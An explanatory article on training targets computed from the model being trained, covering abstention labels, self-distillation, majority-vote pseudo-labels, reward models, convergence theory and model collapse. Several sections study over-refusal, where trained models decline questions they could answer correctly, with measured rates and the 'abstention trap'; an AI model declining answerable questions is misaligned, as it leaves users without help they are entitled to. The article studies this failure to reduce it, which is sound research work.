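# Training targets computed from the model being trained

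## What a model-dependent target is and how it can fail

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, so that its outputs come closer to a target. The target usually comes from outside the model, such as a textbook answer or a reply that a person wrote, and stays the same as the model changes. Some methods instead compute the target from the model they are training. This lets a trainer teach the model things no answer key contains, such as which questions it cannot answer, but the right target can then change during training.

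Suppose a trainer wants a model to admit ignorance, and one of the training questions asks which river flows through Zaragoza. Before training, the trainer asks the question ten times, at settings that let the answers vary, and the model gives the correct answer, the Ebro, only twice. The trainer labels any question the model gets right less than half the time "I don't know", so this question gets that label. Halfway through training, the model names the Ebro seven times in ten, though nobody has taught it the answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) mostly refines and activates knowledge the model already has. But the stored label is still "I don't know", so every further pass over it trains the model to decline a question it can now answer. The paper calls this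 a "dynamic conflict" and counts it among the causes of over-refusal, where a model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

Write x for the input and θ for the model's weights. An ordinary fixed label, y(x), depends on the input alone. A model-dependent target, T(x; θ), is a label, reward or target distribution whose value would change if the model being trained were different. In the Zaragoza case, with μ(x; θ) for the share of sampled answers that are correct and τ for the threshold:

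- T(x; θ) = the reference answer, if μ(x; θ) ≥ τ
- T(x; θ) = "I don't know", if μ(x; θ) < τ

Abstention means answering "I don't know" or declining to answer for lack of knowledge. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that their estimate of what a model can answer depends on the model's weights, the number of answers they sample, and the decoding settings, which control how much the answers vary. Reproducing a target therefore requires the same sample count and decoding settings as well as the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

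### Whether the label or only the samples depend on the model

In the Zaragoza example, the label itself depends on the model. The same is true when a model grades its own answers, or when a trainer treats a label from the model's outputs as the correct answer (a pseudo-label).

Reward models depend on the model in another way. A reward model is trained on comparisons between outputs to predict which one people would prefer. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses sampled from variants of the chat model, and chose the better one. An annotator's choice between two given responses would presumably stay the same however the model later changed, but the responses the model produces do change. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that as training moves the model away from its starting point, the reward model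 has to score outputs unlike any in its training data. Its scores for those outputs can be wrong even though the human labels it was trained on are still valid.

When the model produces its own labels, updating them takes only another run of the model, but the new labels contain the model's current errors. Updating a reward model requires people to label more data, which adds information the model did not have. Meta collected preferences in weekly batches because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on a new distribution of outputs.

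An external anchor is information in the target that the model did not produce, such as a reference answer, a test result or a human judgment. A target can depend on the model and still have an anchor. For example, the label for the Zaragoza question changes with the model, but "Ebro" comes from an answer key.

### How a target changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of a target answer that the model did not write. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Robert and Qader (2026) note in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, that a model trained only on correct beginnings can go wrong once its own output departs from them.

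Reinforcement learning starts from what the model writes itself. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives probabilities to possible outputs, and an on-policy sample is an output drawn from the current model rather than from an older checkpoint or another source. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

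Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes, the rewards from such a group add nothing to the update, even if every answer was wrong.

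The advantage depends on the model even when the rewards come from a fixed answer key. In a group of four answers, a right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 if it is the only right one and +0.58 if three are right. This only rescales the update and doesn't change which answers count as right, so GRPO with an answer key has a fixed target in the sense used here. The target becomes model-dependent when the rewards themselves come from the model.

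Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier checkpoint, the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two agree, and otherwise it can depend on their order. If P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.37, but swapping P and Q gives about 0.51. The penalty in *Llama 2* measures distance from the original policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model near a reference that changed during training.

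Distillation gives a denser signal because a teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token, and a student model learns to match those probabilities. In self-distillation, the teacher and student come from the same weights, but the teacher gets extra information. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026), that information is an expert demonstration that the student never sees. At each position, training raises the student's scores for tokens it gives less probability than the teacher does, and lowers its scores for tokens it gives more. The update changes only the student and treats the teacher's output as a constant, even if the same weights produced that output a moment earlier.

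### Frozen, refreshed and live targets

Let θₜ be the weights at training step t, and θₛ the weights from which the trainer computed the target now in use.

- A frozen target comes from the starting weights, so s = 0 throughout.
- A refreshed target comes from the most recent of a series of checkpoints, for example one every 50 steps.
- A live target comes from the current weights, so s = t.

In self-distillation, the teacher's weights can also be an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, write the rule as φₜ = (1 − α)φₜ₋₁ + αθₜ, where φ is the teacher's weights and θ the student's. With α = 0.04, the student weights that make up the teacher are on average 24 steps old. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) compares frozen, periodically copied, EMA and fully live teachers.

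A frozen teacher is less rigid than a label stored in a file, which stays the same whatever the student writes. The teacher scores each new answer from the student, so its probabilities change with the student's samples even though the rule for computing them is fixed.

### Staleness, feedback and drift

A target is stale if it was computed from an earlier checkpoint and recomputing it from the current model would give a different target. The "I don't know" target for the Zaragoza question becomes stale once the model names the Ebro half the time. Age alone does not make a target stale, so if the model still names the Ebro only twice in ten tries, the target is as good as when the trainer stored it.

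Feedback occurs when training on a target changes the model so that its next target is biased the same way. Majority voting, which uses the most common answer in a group as the pseudo-label, is the clearest example. Suppose the correct answer to a puzzle is 15, but five of eight sampled answers are 12 and three are 15. The vote makes 12 the label. Under GRPO, each 12 then has an advantage of about +0.77 and each 15 about −1.29, so the update pushes hardest against the correct answers. The next vote may well be six to two for 12. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round in this way. None of these labels is stale, because the current model would produce the same label again.

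*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong majority votes: the model's most probable answer is wrong, or a small sample happened to miss the most probable answer. More sampling helps in the second case, but in the first it only makes the wrong label more certain. Adding a self-trained verifier does not necessarily help, because *TRUER* (2026) points out that a verifier that learns from majority answers can inherit their errors.

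Drift is gradual movement of the targets away from what the trainer intended, over many updates. For example, a model that grades its own answers might score long ones slightly higher. Each round of training then makes its answers 5% longer, and the next grader, trained on those answers, uses the new length as its baseline. After fifteen rounds the answers are twice as long, though the trainer never intended this and no single round looked odd. Here feedback causes the drift, but an imperfect reward or noise can cause it too. Comparing each round with the one before will hardly show the drift, so the comparison has to be with a fixed reference.

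A run can also end in collapse, a sharp loss of accuracy or variety in which the model settles on a few outputs. Collapse may be hard to reverse. For example, if a policy abstains in every sample, all the rewards in each group are equal and give GRPO no learning signal. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls falling into this state an "abstention trap".

### Why recomputing more often is not always safer

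Recomputing a target more often brings θₛ closer to θₜ and so reduces staleness, but it also removes a point of comparison. Setting aside the extra information that a self-distillation teacher receives, suppose one noisy update raises the student's probability for a wrong token from 0.30 to 0.40. A teacher frozen before that update still assigns the token 0.30, so the next step pulls the student back. A live teacher now assigns 0.40 as well, so the next step doesn't correct the error. Guo and colleagues explain that close coupling is dangerous because the teacher no longer holds an earlier state that could counteract the student's errors. Robert and Qader point out that a frozen teacher, however, does not reflect the student's progress and soon becomes obsolete. Periodic copying is a compromise, though the errors in a copy taken at a bad moment affect every step until the next copy.

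An external anchor eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Gao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both replace stored abstention labels with live ones, counting a question as answerable if at least one answer in the current group matches the reference. This would fix the Zaragoza problem, but the label still depends on how often the model attempts an answer. Suppose a model is right in one attempt out of five, and groups contain 16 samples. If it always attempts an answer, the chance that a group contains no right answer is 0.8¹⁶, about 3%. If it abstains three times in four, only one sample in twenty is right, and the chance rises to 0.95¹⁶, about 44%. The model knows just as much in both cases, but abstaining more makes the question about fifteen times as likely to be labeled unanswerable, which rewards abstention. Both methods also penalize abstaining on answerable questions,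 which has the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger depends on how strongly the target responds to changes in the model, and this also determines whether a loop settles at all.

### The families of model-dependent targets

Seven families of methods compute targets this way. Abstention labels can be frozen: *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's answers with reference answers once, before training. A variant uses only the agreement among the model's answers to decide which questions count as uncertain. Abstention rewards in reinforcement learning are live, since they depend on the answers the model gives during training.

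*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) studies self-report training, which teaches a model to describe its own behaviour. The correct answer is whatever the model does, so the main risk is that a label describes an earlier version of the model. In majority voting, by contrast, the correct answer doesn't depend on the model, and training doesn't use it. *CoRE* (2026), for example, uses reference answers only for evaluation and later analysis.

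*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes constitutional training, a method developed at Anthropic. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and a model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the developers of a chat product retrain their reward model as each new batch of preferences arrives.

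| Family | What the trainer computes from the model | External anchor | Usual time of recomputation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention labels | Whether its answers are correct or agree with each other | Reference answers | Never: set once before training | Zhang and colleagues |
| Abstention rewards | Whether any answer in the sampled group is correct | Reference answers | Every step | Gao and colleagues |
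| Self-report labels | What it actually does on a given input | None for the behaviour it reports | Once, or every set number of steps | *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* |
| Self-distillation | Next-token probabilities of a better-informed copy | Demonstration, reference solution or test feedback that the copy sees | Probabilities at every step; teacher weights never, at intervals or continuously | Shenfeld and colleagues |
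| Majority-vote labels | Its most common answer | None | Every step | *CoRE* |
| Self-critique and self-judging | Critiques, revisions and verdicts | Written principles; human labels for helpfulness | Once per training stage | Bai and colleagues |
| Reward models | The outputs that people compare | Human preferences | With each new batch of comparisons | *Llama 2* |

An entry in the anchor column means that some outside information enters the target, and the amount varies. In constitutional training, people write the principles, but the judging model's interpretation of them determines each harmlessness verdict. If the current policy is the judge, that interpretation can change from one round to the next even though the text of the principles stays the same.

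## Predicting whether a training loop settles, degrades or diverges

A training loop settles if each change in the model causes a smaller change in the next target. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a convergence condition for predictions that alter what they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. But the mathematics requires only that the data depend on the model, so it also applies when a trainer computes labels from the model or fits a reward model to its samples.

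They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from a model with weights θ. Repeated risk minimization means fitting a model to the current data as well as possible, letting the data change in response, and fitting again:

θₜ₊₁ = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

### Stable points and optimal points

A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. An optimal point is the model with the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature x, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, but the true probability is ½ + (m + εθ)x, which depends partly on the prediction. Under squared loss, the stable point is θ = m/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is θ = m/(1 − 2ε).

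Suppose m and ε are both 0.2, and x is +1. At the stable point, θ = 0.25, the model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. At the optimal point, θ = 0.33, the model predicts an 83% chance, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. The loss is still slightly lower at the optimal point (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. Retraining from there would move θ back toward 0.25.

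The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this second way of lowering the loss "steering", as opposed to learning. It compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. A loop can therefore settle on wrong answers. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer in every majority vote is at a stable point.

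### The convergence condition

The simplest case has a model that is a single number θ, squared loss, and data with mean 1 + εθ. The best fit under squared loss is the mean of the data, so each round gives:

θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ

With ε = 0.5 and a start at 0, the model goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and converges to 2. The remaining distance halves every round. With ε = 1.1, it goes to 1, 2.1, 3.31 and 4.64, and after 50 rounds it is above 1,100. A fixed point still exists, at −10, but each round multiplies the model's distance from it by 1.1.

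For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the weights move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
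- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning the least amount by which it curves upward as the weights change. A large γ gives a sharply defined best fit, which a small change in the data barely moves.
- β is the smoothness constant, a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the weights change. A large β allows a small change in the data to move the best fit a long way.

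Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the loop settles if this factor is below 1. In the one-number case, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one assumption is missing. If the loss is linear in θ, and so has no curvature, retraining can jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Retraining can also fail to settle if the data change abruptly with θ. For example, if all the data equal 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, the model alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. The "I don't know" rule from the Zaragoza example has a similar threshold, because a question the model gets right 49% of the time gets a completely different label from one it gets right 51% of the time. The share of "I don't know" labels changes more smoothly over thousands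 of questions with different scores, but the label of any one question can still flip.

The number of updates between recomputations also matters, but only for some kinds of feedback. If ε is −1.1, the data move away from the model, and full refitting gives 1, −0.1, 1.11, −0.22 and 1.24, swinging more widely each time. If each round instead moves the model a tenth of the way to the new mean, it settles at about 0.48, so frequent recomputation with small updates can correct overshooting. It cannot prevent divergence caused by a target that reinforces itself, and with ε = +1.1 the same small steps only slow the divergence.

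### What a fixed signal adds

The condition above covers only weak feedback. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the case where feedback is strong but part of the target does not depend on the model. In the basic version, the average target is a·f* + b·f, where f* is the fixed part (the "stable signal"), f is the model's current prediction, and a and b are their respective strengths. In video recommendation, f* might be the quality of a video and b the effect of showing it more prominently.

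Plain retraining converges here only if b lies between −1 and 1. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction changes the factor per round from b to b/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty can make retraining converge however strong the feedback is. In the one-number case with ε = 1.1, a penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the update (1 + 1.1θ)/1.5, which converges to 2.5, while δ = 1 gives convergence to about 1.1. The penalty changes the size of the answer, and Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not their absolute values.

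Hardt's penalty pulls predictions toward zero, and a pull toward any other fixed point gives the same factor. If the penalty instead measures distance from the latest model, the update becomes (1 + 1.1θ + 0.5θ)/1.5 and the factor is about 1.07, so the model still diverges, but more slowly. By analogy, a KL penalty whose reference keeps moving with the policy can slow a self-reinforcing loop without stopping it.

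Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback, b, using three consecutive models. With no penalty, b is the ratio of the second change to the first. In the case with ε = 0.5, the model moves from 0 to 1 to 1.5, so the changes are 1 and 0.5 and the ratio is 0.5. A trainer can then calculate the end point, 2, without running the remaining rounds. The method fails if the feedback or the fixed signal changes during training.

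Hardt's results on language models are proofs, and the paper reports no training runs. The proofs assume unlimited data and a model that exactly reproduces the next-token probabilities of its training data. If a share λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real data, the model's error is multiplied by λ each round. With 10% real data, λ is 0.9, and the error falls to a tenth of its initial size in 22 rounds.

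Keeping all the old data slows this correction. If every round adds a fixed amount of real text and a fixed amount of generated text to a growing pool, the error falls roughly as t^(−s) after t rounds, where s is the fraction of each addition that is real. If that fraction is 10%, reducing the error to a tenth would take about ten billion rounds.

With no real data, λ is 1 and the model in this analysis does not change, so it neither improves nor collapses. The collapse that other researchers observe comes from factors the proofs leave out, mainly the limited number of samples.

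### How repeated sampling removes variety

A simple training loop draws 100 samples from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable), and repeats with samples from the new distribution. With n samples, each fitted variance is on average (n − 1)/n times the previous one, or 0.99 times here. It shrinks because it measures spread around the samples' own mean, which is closer to them than the mean of the distribution they came from. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ times the original, or about 37% of it.

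*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even when the formula for estimating it is corrected to be right on average. This happens because the errors multiply from round to round. If each round multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves 0.75 of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average from falling.

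Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated this 10,000 times with 100 samples per round and a known mean. After 100 rounds, the variance had fallen below 5% of its original value in about 10% of runs. After 500 rounds, it had done so in over 70%, but the largest variance in any run was more than 10,000 times the original. They argue that the typical run matters more than the average because a developer trains only one sequence of models. For the maximum-likelihood version above, a typical run keeps about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds, compared with an average of 37%.

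When outcomes are discrete, such as words or answers, rare ones disappear first. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. A model that matches those samples exactly gives the missing outcome zero probability, so it can never reappear. Shumailov and colleagues show that repeating this process must eventually leave a single outcome. They add that real models can also err because they cannot represent the true distribution or because training does not find the best fit.

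### Replacing or accumulating data

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each generation of the model then produced continuations of the training passages, on which the next generation trained. Performance on real text fell when the researchers kept none of the original data, but fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

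Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two training loops, one that replaces the old data with new data each round and one that adds the new data to the old. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a dataset of the same size for the next round. The figures below are losses on held-out stories, where lower is better. A low sampling temperature favors the most probable tokens.

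| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulating | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, about 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not run |

Accumulation also gives later models more data, and so more training steps. To check whether this explained the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the older data but let the generated dataset grow to the same size. The 9-million-parameter model's loss at round 4 was then 2.18, better than 2.39 but still worse than at the start. Keeping the older data therefore helps in itself. The low-temperature runs suggest that any pipeline that trains on a model's most probable outputs is at risk, because such sampling removes variety by design.

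They also proved a result for linear regression. The test error after n rounds is a constant multiplied by:

- n, if each round replaces the data
- 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, if each round replaces the data with a growing dataset
- 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n², if the data accumulate

After 100 rounds, these sums are 100, about 5.2 and about 1.6. The third sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, because the data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool when they arrive, and their effect on the squared error is 1/i².

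In the same paper's experiment with generated faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses became rare.

### What later work changed

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some papers count any rise in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. This is why two groups disagreed about whether the same graph, in which the error doubled and then leveled off, showed collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on a growing mixture of real and generated web text to lose some rare content but not to fail catastrophically.

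One objection to the early experiments is that they replaced their data between rounds of training, whereas existing web data remains available after a model is trained. That objection is weaker for model-dependent targets, because these loops do replace their data. On-policy methods usually discard each batch of samples after use, and a label recomputed from the current model overwrites the previous one.

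If a model exactly copies the frequencies in its own samples each round, the expected number of rounds before it produces only one output is proportional to the number of samples per round multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the starting distribution. For web-scale data, this means trillions of rounds. But if a trainer draws eight samples per round for one question with two equally likely answers, one answer would take over in about ten rounds. Real updates move the model only part of the way toward the sample frequencies, so collapse takes longer.

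Xu and colleagues calculated how fast the number of samples must grow to prevent collapse. If the errors are random, growth slightly faster than linear in the number of rounds is enough. If each round also adds an error in the same direction, the growth may need to be faster than quadratic. For example, suppose a mean is estimated in every round with a random error of about 0.1. Over 100 rounds, these errors partly cancel and typically add up to about 1, while a constant bias of 0.1 adds up to 10. Over many rounds, a grader biased slightly toward long answers is therefore more dangerous than one whose errors are equally large but random.

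For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) extended the earlier results from averages to individual runs. With probability 1, replacing the data leads to collapse and accumulating it avoids collapse. The guarantee is less clear for other models, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse. A pool that grows forever also becomes expensive, so some trainers sample a fixed number of examples from it. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), experiments show that such sampling reduces collapse, particularly with careful data selection.

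*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on each other's outputs. A model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if those data come only from stable sources. A frozen teacher is one such source, though the student also inherits the teacher's errors.

### What carries over to neural networks

Several assumptions of these theories fail for neural networks. The loss of a network is not convex in its weights, so there is no γ to put into Perdomo and colleagues' condition. Hardt avoids this problem by analyzing predictions instead of weights, but assumes that training can fit every context separately. In a real network, training on one question changes the answers to others. The notation D(θ) also assumes that the data depend only on the current weights. An EMA teacher or a store of old samples violates this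 assumption, because both depend on earlier weights.

The theory therefore cannot guarantee that a particular run will converge, but it does imply that a trainer should measure how much the target changes when the model's behaviour changes. For example, if abstention rises by 4 percentage points and the resulting labels would raise it by 1 more point, the feedback is weak, but if they would raise it by 5 more, the increases will grow.

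The live abstention labels from the previous section are an example. Suppose a model is right in a share p of its attempts at a question, and abstains at a rate A. A group of 16 samples contains no right answer with probability (1 − p(1 − A))¹⁶. For simplicity, suppose each round of training makes the abstention rate equal to this probability, ignoring any extra penalty for abstaining. For p = 0.2 and a starting rate of 75%, abstention falls to 44%, 15% and 5%, and settles at about 3%. For p = 0.05, abstention rises even from a starting rate of zero, to 44%, 63%, 74% and 81%, and approaches 100%.

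The difference depends on the slope near full abstention, which is 16p. If the slope is above 1, a few attempts are enough to pull the model away from full abstention. If it is below 1, the model returns to full abstention. The boundary is a success rate of one in 16 with groups of 16, and one in 32 with groups of 32. With groups of 32, abstention on the question with p = 0.05 would settle at about 34%.

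## Labelling questions "I don't know" from the model's own answers

Abstention labels recomputed during training can create a runaway feedback loop because they depend on how often the model already abstains. Labels computed once, before training, avoid this loop because the model's later behavior doesn't affect them. However, they can become outdated as the model changes, and they often teach it to decline questions it used to answer well.

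The offline procedure applies the rule from the Zaragoza example to a whole training set. The starting model answers each question several times, often ten. If the share of correct answers, μ, is below the threshold τ, the trainer makes "I don't know" the target. Otherwise, the trainer keeps a correct answer as the target. The trainer then fine-tunes the starting model on these targets.

### Where to draw the line

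In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues sampled only one answer per question. Their main version keeps the reference answer and adds "I am sure" after it if the model's own answer was correct, and "I am unsure" if not. The model therefore still trains on the reference answers to questions it got wrong. A single answer is also a noisy test, because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and those questions would be labelled "I am sure".

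A variant of R-Tuning replaces the answers to questions the model missed with expressions of uncertainty. After this training, LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, answered 44% of the test questions from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and got 87% of those right, or about 38% of all the questions. The same model fine-tuned on every reference answer answered all the questions and got 67% right. Accuracy on answered questions is therefore of little use unless the number answered is also reported.

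*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known if at least one was correct. For known questions, the target was one of the model's own correct answers, so the training added no new facts. The paper measured over-refusal as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training but declined afterwards. This share was 9.9% for LLaMA2-Chat-13B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

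Another version has no threshold. It turns every sampled answer into a separate training example and replaces only the wrong ones with a refusal, so a question with three right answers in ten contributes three answers and seven refusals. If the model later gets four right, recomputing changes one example in ten instead of flipping the label for the whole question. The model trained this way declined 68% of the questions it could not answer, compared with 48%, but over-refusal rose to 15.9%.

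Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure called knowledge probing. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about a snippet of its pre-training data, then answered it several times without the snippet. It then checked the answers for correctness against the snippet and separately scored how informative they were. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training target. The snippet comes from outside the model, but the correctness labels still depend on how the model interprets it.

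*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the strictest rule, counting a question as known only if all ten of the model's answers were correct.

| Method | Answers per question | When the model gets a refusal or "unsure" target |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | The answer is wrong |
| Yang and colleagues, with a threshold | 10 | All ten are wrong |
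| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Several | The answers are consistently informative and wrong |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | At least one is wrong |

A question with two right answers in ten is thus known under Yang and colleagues' rule but unknown under Cheng and colleagues' rule. Luck can also affect the labels when the threshold is extreme. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of getting all ten answers right, so the strictest rule usually labels the question "I don't know". Under the most lenient rule, a question the model gets right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of counting as known.

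### How much over-refusal the labels cause

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on their labels. The model then correctly answered 28.57% of test questions in TriviaQA and 15.93% in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Zhu and colleagues cite these results as drops in accuracy from 45.05% and 24.65%, respectively.

The two starting figures are the shares of test questions that the starting model answered correctly ten times out of ten, not its accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues tested the same model, it got 54.0% of TriviaQA and 29.3% of Natural Questions right. The model therefore probably lost more correct answers than the cited figures suggest. Some of this loss was intended, since the rule requires the model to decline even a question it gets right nine times in ten.

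Cheng and colleagues' breakdown of the TriviaQA results gives a better measure of over-refusal. Of all the questions, 19.24% were labelled "known" but declined by the fine-tuned model. These were about 43% of the questions the model had answered correctly ten times in a row before fine-tuning.

The training method is partly at fault, because supervised fine-tuning shows the model a right answer to a known question but never shows it that a refusal would be wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For known questions, the preferred answer was a correct one and the rejected answer was "I don't know". For unknown questions, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer. Correct answers on TriviaQA recovered to 39.30%, while correct refusals fell from 46.19% to 38.59% of all questions.

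When the Llama model was trained on labels computed from Mistral and Baichuan instead of its own answers, its correct answers fell to 18.35% and 8.85%, respectively. This supports computing the labels from the model being trained, but the Mistral and Baichuan datasets also contained more "I don't know" labels, which may explain part of the drop.

### Conflicting labels and stale labels

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two faults in the labels. In a dynamic conflict, which is the staleness problem from the Zaragoza example, fine-tuning makes a question answerable but its label stays "I don't know". In a static conflict, which is present before training starts, the model represents two questions in nearly the same way but their labels are opposite.

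Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two airports. The model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in. It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, but the reference answer is Rockford. Training then rewards answering the first question and refusing the second, and a model that cannot tell the two questions apart may learn to refuse both.

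To measure how common such pairs are, they compared the model's internal vector for each question labeled "I don't know" with the most similar vector among the known questions. They counted a conflict if the cosine similarity was above a cutoff such as 0.97, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Many of the "I don't know" questions had a conflict.

For the dynamic conflict, they ran a rehearsal, which is a trial fine-tuning on questions the model already answers correctly and with high certainty, to see what else changes. They used LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Correctness here means the probability the model gives to the right option. Before the rehearsal, correctness was below 0.5 on 5,175 questions. After training on 1,000 questions, it had risen on 3,571 of those 5,175, or 69%.

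That figure shows that labels can start to go out of date quickly, but it counts any rise, even from 0.10 to 0.12, so it doesn't mean that 69% of the labels became wrong. The same rehearsal raised correctness on only about 13% of the questions that began at 0.5 or higher. Correctness had little room to rise on some of those questions, but the pattern would also appear if training pulled extreme probabilities toward the middle.

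On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of right answers among ten samples, the effect was much smaller. Only 12% of the questions with correctness below 0.5 improved (5,034 of 42,457). Rehearsing on 8,000 questions instead of 1,000 raised this to about 23%. How quickly labels become outdated evidently depends on the task and on how much the model has been trained, so a trainer has to measure it for each run, for instance by relabeling a sample of questions.

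### Selecting labels by forecast

Zhu and colleagues' repair, called CRaFT, keeps the labels frozen but tries to leave out those likely to cause trouble. It adds two measurements to correctness. One is certainty, σ, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option or when its ten sampled answers resemble each other in meaning. The other is Δμ, the change in correctness during a rehearsal. The selection then works as follows:

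1. Measure correctness and certainty for every question.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly and with high certainty, then measure again.
3. Put questions with μ ≥ τ in the known pool.
4. Put questions with μ < τ and Δμ < 0 in the "I don't know" pool, and discard the other questions below τ.
5. Keep the most certain questions in the known pool and the least certain in the "I don't know" pool, with four refusals for every answer.
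6. Fine-tune the original model, not the rehearsed copy, on the result.

Using certainty is meant to reduce static conflicts. A tiny difference between two questions can change the right answer while the model's certainty stays about the same, so taking the two groups from opposite ends of the certainty scale moves the groups apart. This selection also leaves out questions on which the model is confidently wrong, such as the one about Rockford, so CRaFT doesn't directly teach the model to decline them.

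The rehearsal may not accurately predict the real run. It contains no refusals, whereas four-fifths of the real training examples are refusals. For LLaMA3 on TriviaQA, the rehearsal's maximum learning rate was also an eighth of the real run's, so the model probably changed less during the rehearsal.

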